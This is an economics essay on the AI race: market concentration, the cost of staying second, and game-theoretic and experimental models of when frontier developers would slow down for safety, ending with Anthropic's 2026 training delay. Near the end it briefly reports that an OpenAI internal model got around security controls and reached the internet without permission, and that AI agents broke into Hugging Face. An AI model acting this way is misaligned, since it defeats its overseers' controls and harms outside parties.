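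Korinek and Vipra also warn that the market could tip, meaning that an early lead grows by itself until one company has nearly all the customers. This could happen if data from users improves a model, which then attracts more users. They worry about vertical integration as well, meaning that one company owns several stages of production. Google, for example, makes its own chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and puts them into its search engine and phones.

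In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to the wider argument that AI resembles a railway, which one company can run more cheaply than two. They accept that building the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that each improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power than the last, while better methods steadily reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance. A follower can therefore match today's best model six months later for a fraction of the price.

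Goldstein and Salib also think that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Progress then depends on the quality of these problems, which engineers can write without a huge customer base. Goldstein and Salib note that most warnings of monopoly, including Korinek and Vipra's, came before this change.

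The reply is convincing about user data but less so about scale. If customers care mostly about having the best model now, being able to match it in six months isn't enough. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also allow that developers may learn from use in some fields, such as coding, even though business contracts usually forbid training on customers' data.

A stronger case for winner-take-most is that AI could speed up its own development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing, describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Suppose a follower stays six months behind. If AI doubles the pace of research, those six months contain as much progress as a year did before, so the leader's product is further ahead even though the delay is the same. If only the leader's research speeds up, the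 delay grows too.

Whether that happens depends partly on who can use the best models. As long as developers sell them to everyone, a laggard can use the leader's AI in its own research. The OECD warns that leading developers may instead give only selected partners access to their most capable models, which could favour large established companies. A developer could also keep its best model for its own researchers.

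The record since 2023 suggests that the AI market supports several winners. But it is weak evidence about self-improving AI, because people did nearly all of the research for most of that time.

### What a company must spend to stay second

The OECD's figures imply that the price of a given level of quality falls by about half each year. A developer that stopped improving its models and tried to live off its existing customers would have to keep halving its prices to match its rivals. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that developers can't stop and collect their profits, and cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016.

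AI developers have been compared to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but EMI had put all of its scanner revenue into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

By a rough calculation, little of the second-place payoff would survive without further research. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached a rate of about $50 billion a year by the end of September. The calculation assumes that OpenAI spends 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers, as Anthropic did in the first half of the year, and leaves out OpenAI's other costs.

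| If research stops, revenue halves every | Total income after serving customers |
|---|---|
| Year | $61 billion |
| Six months | $31 billion |
| Three months | $15 billion |

Even the largest of these is about 5 per cent of the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking. Nearly all of that value depends on continued investment, so the runner-up in AI has to earn most of its payoff. If it could get that payoff by copying the leader for free, companies would have a reason to wait for others to innovate first.

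However, part of OpenAI's current spending is probably an attempt to regain first place. If Goldstein and Salib are right about the cost of following, a company content to stay six months behind could spend much less, but its product would be less attractive.

Long-term computing contracts make it harder for an AI company to quit the race. Anthropic's commitments had reached $895 billion by the end of September, and Kahn reports that it must pay much of this even if customers barely use its models. Such a company saves little by quitting unless someone else takes over its contracts. In late 2026 it could probably have found someone to do so, because computing was so scarce that Anthropic paid extra for it. If demand for AI fell, the company would be more likely to want to quit, but its computers would also be harder to rent out.

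Size doesn't remove the financial strain either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter. But it spent a record $51.4 billion on capital investments such as data centres, and paid out $9.1 billion more cash than it took in, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

### Do cheap followers reduce the second prize?

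Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what other developers can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer if the runner-up's model does it and $80 if a nearly free open model does. The runner-up can charge at most $20. If the open model improves until its work is worth $95, the limit falls to $5. The leader's price falls too, but the leader started with a larger advantage over the open model, so the runner-up loses its profit first.

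Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin profit margins. Second place could then bring in a lot of revenue but be worth little. First place would also be worth much less than Anthropic's valuation implies.

So far, cheap followers have not stopped the runner-up's revenue from growing. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter while it cut prices aggressively. The low revenue of Chinese developers suggests that many customers will pay more for a better model. One researcher, replying to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, argued that open Chinese models are falling further behind, citing an American government evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If that continues, the price limit will matter less for the most demanding work than for routine tasks.

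### Who has left and who has stayed

Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build its own models, left the race early. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Unlike an earned second prize, payments like this reward a laggard for leaving.

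Other companies never relied on having a leading model. Pejic notes that Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with models from other developers. Both sell those models through their cloud businesses, so they can profit from AI whichever developer is ahead.

Meta and xAI have stayed in the race, though Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that both have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its early Llama models partly because they were too far behind to sell. Meta could afford to do this because its income comes from advertising. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. SpaceX's other businesses now back xAI. A smaller second-place payoff might not drive out companies like these, because they can pay for their models with money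 from their other businesses.

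## Can an AI leader ease off when second place pays?

Meta and SpaceX can afford to stay in the AI race even if second place pays badly, so a leader that waits for every rival to quit may never slow down. But a leader that would lose little by being overtaken could slow down while its rivals are still racing.

### Do leaders work less hard than followers?

Economists have long asked whether a market leader invests more in the next invention than its challengers do. *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* describes two answers for races in which the winner takes everything. One, which Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1985, is that the leader invests less than each follower when the number of competitors is fixed. The leader already earns money from its current product, which the new one would replace, so it gains less than a follower would by succeeding soon.

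The result reverses when anyone can enter. In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro finds that the leader then has more reason to invest than any outsider. The leader in this model commits to its research before the others do. If it holds back, more outsiders enter, so holding back doesn't protect its current product. Few companies can afford to build the most capable AI models, so the case with a fixed number of competitors is probably closer to the AI race.

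Sharing the reward may change both results. For example, suppose that in an innovation race, a pace of x costs x²/2 a year, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the leader's current product earns 0.05 a year until somebody succeeds. In a winner-take-all race, whoever succeeds gets 1 and the other gets nothing. In a shared market, the leader still gets 1 if it succeeds, but if the follower succeeds, the leader and the follower get 0.44 each.

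| | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.66 | 0.69 | 9 months |
| Follower's success splits the market | 0.38 | 0.33 | 17 months |

With a shared market, the leader works much more slowly than it would if the loser got nothing, because losing now leaves it with 0.44. It still works harder than the follower, because only the leader can win the whole market.

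### What does a month's delay cost?

An AI company has another reason to slow down if racing could cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares this reason with what the company would lose by falling behind. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. A company that uses a smaller share finishes later, when safety researchers know more. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the payoffs of all three.

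If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps B, and one of them also wins a prize of Π for commercial leadership. The second-place payoff is therefore L = B, the first prize is W = B + Π, and the prize gap is Π. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning Π but doesn't guarantee it. In Gan's main example, a company that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning Π.

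Suppose Π is three times B, all three companies are level, and one considers finishing a month later. Waiting longer for its money would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent at Gan's interest rate. Its chance of winning Π would also fall from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which would reduce its expected payoff by another 2.5 per cent. The delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 2.75 per cent of its current level.

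However, each company accounts for only a third of the danger. If a month's delay by all three would improve the chance of survival by 6 per cent, a delay by one would improve it by only 2 per cent, and that company would keep racing. A month's delay by everyone would have to save about 8.3 per cent before any company chose to slow down alone. In general, the saving has to exceed this hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1) · Π/(Π + NB)

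N is the number of companies, r is the monthly interest rate (0.25 per cent), and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds. If a common rule slowed every company equally, their odds would not change, and they would all accept a month's delay that saved more than r.

A larger B lowers the hurdle, because a company that misses the prize still has something worth protecting. The table shows the results for a fixed κ. "Prize share" is Π as a fraction of everything the three companies stand to earn.

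| Prize share | Loser's payoff compared with the winner's | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 12% | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |

In the lottery contest, adding the same amount to both prizes doesn't change effort, because the gap between them stays the same. In this model, it slows the companies down, because they all have more to lose in a catastrophe. Doubling both B and Π changes nothing, so a larger market makes companies more careful only if the second-place payoff grows faster than the prize for leadership.

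These numbers illustrate the direction of the effect of a better second place, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan chose κ so that companies in the middle row spend 50 per cent of their computing on research. Observers can infer only the product of κ and the prize share from how companies race, because a big prize that depends little on speed would produce the same race as a smaller prize that depends on it more.

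The prize may also matter less if the danger is smaller. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, companies in the model would spend more than half of their computing on research even without a prize, because they are impatient for their money and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, although these don't assume a race at full speed.

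### What if a good second place keeps another company in?

The number of companies in Gan's model is fixed, and no company can drop out. Each keeps B no matter how little research it does. A company that cut its research almost to nothing would finish after 69 months instead of 18, but the delay would reduce B's value by only about 12 per cent.

B is therefore close to an unearned second prize, whereas an AI company that stopped improving its models would soon lose most of its income. If companies had to keep up to collect B, easing off would risk both B and Π, so they would have more reason to race.

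Gan's results for different numbers of companies suggest roughly how much dropout could reduce the chance of catastrophe. When Π is three times B, that chance is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. If all its rivals quit, a company would slow to the pace of the common rule, where the chance is 6 per cent.

Suppose a third company will quit if the loser gets only a quarter as much as the winner, but will stay for anything better. Gan's figures then imply these risks:

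| Loser's payoff compared with the winner's | Companies in the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 53% |
| 33% | 3 | About 66% |
| 50% | 3 | 49% |

Raising the second-place payoff slightly makes the race more dangerous, because it brings back a competitor without doing much to narrow the gap between the first- and second-place payoffs. A large increase narrows the gap enough to more than offset the danger from the extra competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when the laggard can leave. It is only an assumption that a third company would quit at that point.

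### When one company slows alone

A leader that slows down also has to consider how its rivals will respond. In Gan's model, if N companies start level and one slows a little, the others slow too only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With two companies, this is always true. With three, the winner must earn more than four times as much as a loser, and with four, more than nine times as much.

When one company slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The rival has a reason to slow down too, because it now has more to lose in a catastrophe. But its odds are also closer to even, where a little extra speed changes them most, and that is a reason to speed up.

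Suppose one of three companies slows down, raising a rival's chance of winning from 33 to 40 per cent. The rival's gain from a further head start, relative to its expected payoff, falls by about 6 per cent if losers get a tenth as much as the winner, but rises by about 3 per cent if they get half as much. So although a good payoff for second place makes all three companies slower to begin with, it also makes the other two less likely to follow if one slows further.

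In Gan's main example, Π is exactly three times B, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown, though they do react to a large one. If one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three follow the rule. One company's restraint thus achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would.

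Publishing research could slow everyone without such a rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the common pace. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the reward for speed.

### Letting a rival catch up

In Gan's model, each company chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't respond to a rival. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In this model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster could end both companies' profits while the more capable company is ahead of safety research.

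Fudenberg and Koh describe one way the companies could behave, which they call the pacing profile. A company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with safety research, they advance only as fast as safety research does. If it is too far behind, the leader never stops.

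The leader thus gives up its lead while its rival is still racing. It can do so because it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level.

Whether this works depends on the danger and on how progress affects profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. There are three possibilities:

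- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If the danger is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If the danger is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The danger is the yearly chance of disaster, if that chance is the same whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The lower limit is the extra yearly profit growth both companies get if both race instead of pacing. The upper limit is the growth a company gives up by slowing down when its rival never slows down.

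The example below shows that a small β may not help the leader slow down, even though the leader then loses less by being overtaken. In the example, safety research advances at half of full speed, and the danger is 3 per cent a year.

| Gain from own progress, α | Loss from rival's progress, β | Racing only, if danger is below | Pacing only, if danger is above | Result at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
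| 10% | 8% | 1% | 5% | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 5% | Racing |
| 4% | 2% | 1% | 2% | Pacing |

In the second row, a rival's progress hurts a company less, but the company's own progress is as profitable as before. Racing together is now so profitable that both companies accept the danger. In the third row, the gain from a company's own progress and the loss from its rival's progress shrink by the same amount, as they would if the companies took fewer customers from each other. Racing then brings little advantage, so both companies pace.

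In this model, therefore, a better payoff for the company that falls behind slows the companies only if getting ahead also becomes less profitable. This differs from Gan's model, in which a larger B slows the companies even if Π stays the same.

In the middle range, both companies would usually be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader whose rival never slows down. The leader keeps racing, because slowing down would leave it with about 1.5 per cent less.

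Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's progress only when a model is released, one of them can race in private and build a lead before its rival finds out. With the values in the first row of the table but the danger lowered to 2 per cent, pacing remains possible if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is no more than about three years. That limit falls to about seven months when the danger is 1.2 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by revealing what each company has built.

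Development costs nothing in this model, so a laggard never has a financial reason to quit. Like Gan's model, it can show when a leader would slow down if its rival stays in the race, but not whether the second-place payoff keeps the rival there.

### Are people more careful when they are ahead?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put similar choices to people online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

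The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

*Humans Are More Diverse* models this same game, so losers kept their earnings from the rounds but got no share of the prize. A loser would keep between 5.4 and 16.6 units in a race of the expected nine rounds, so the game was close to winner-take-all.

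Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The other player's last move mattered most. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were nearly twice as high.

Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and is only just statistically significant. It loses significance when the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. After rounds in which participants had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly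 more likely to choose it again.

The rules may also explain some of the leaders' caution. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so leaders had more reason to worry about one than laggards did. If a catastrophe hit everyone, laggards would have just as much to fear.

The experiment suggests that a laggard who stays in the race may take more risks, and that a leader may respond by taking more risks too. It can't show whether a better second prize would make a leader ease off or keep a laggard in the race, because it never varied what the loser received and participants had no option to leave and keep their earnings.

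### Anthropic's training delay

The leading AI company slowed down slightly in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly to give safety work time to keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had both responded favourably.

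On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that included alignment.

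Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training in the summer, after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

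Both the leader and the runner-up therefore slowed down while the other was still competing. A leader can evidently ease off somewhat before its rivals quit.

It is less clear how much Anthropic eased off. A six-week training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks if Anthropic makes up most of the lost time or its rivals reach the same capabilities anyway.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the delay might reduce Anthropic's expected payoff. Suppose the company starts level with two rivals and finishes a full six weeks later than it otherwise would. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to 31.1 per cent. If losers get a quarter as much as the winner, its expected payoff falls by 3.4 per cent, before counting any benefit from greater safety. The loss is smaller when losers get more. It is 1.7 per cent if they get half as much as the winner,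 and 5.1 per cent if they get a tenth. A company that feared a catastrophe might accept any of these losses.

The timing doesn't show why Anthropic delayed training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, so it could easily afford a short pause. It was also under growing pressure from critics of the industry's safety record. OpenAI's delays followed security failures, and there is no sign that a change in the value of second place prompted them.

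Anthropic has asked for rules that would slow its rivals as well. In June, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. In November, Amodei proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

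A leader would lose less by slowing under a rule that binds every company than by slowing alone, because its rivals couldn't use the time to catch up. That is a reason to doubt a leader's motives for proposing such a rule, but laggards could benefit too. In Gan's model, equal companies all gain from one, and Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal even though their companies were behind.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, their main joint commitment so far. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's calculations suggest that more capability research would offset some of the benefit of extra safety work alone. If every company raised safety's share of its computing from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise capability research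 from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". His call for verifiable pacing fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain.

Amodei has also limited how far Anthropic would slow down. In the November essay, he rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A large second-place income would do little to ease that concern, because the enmity behind it is not about money.
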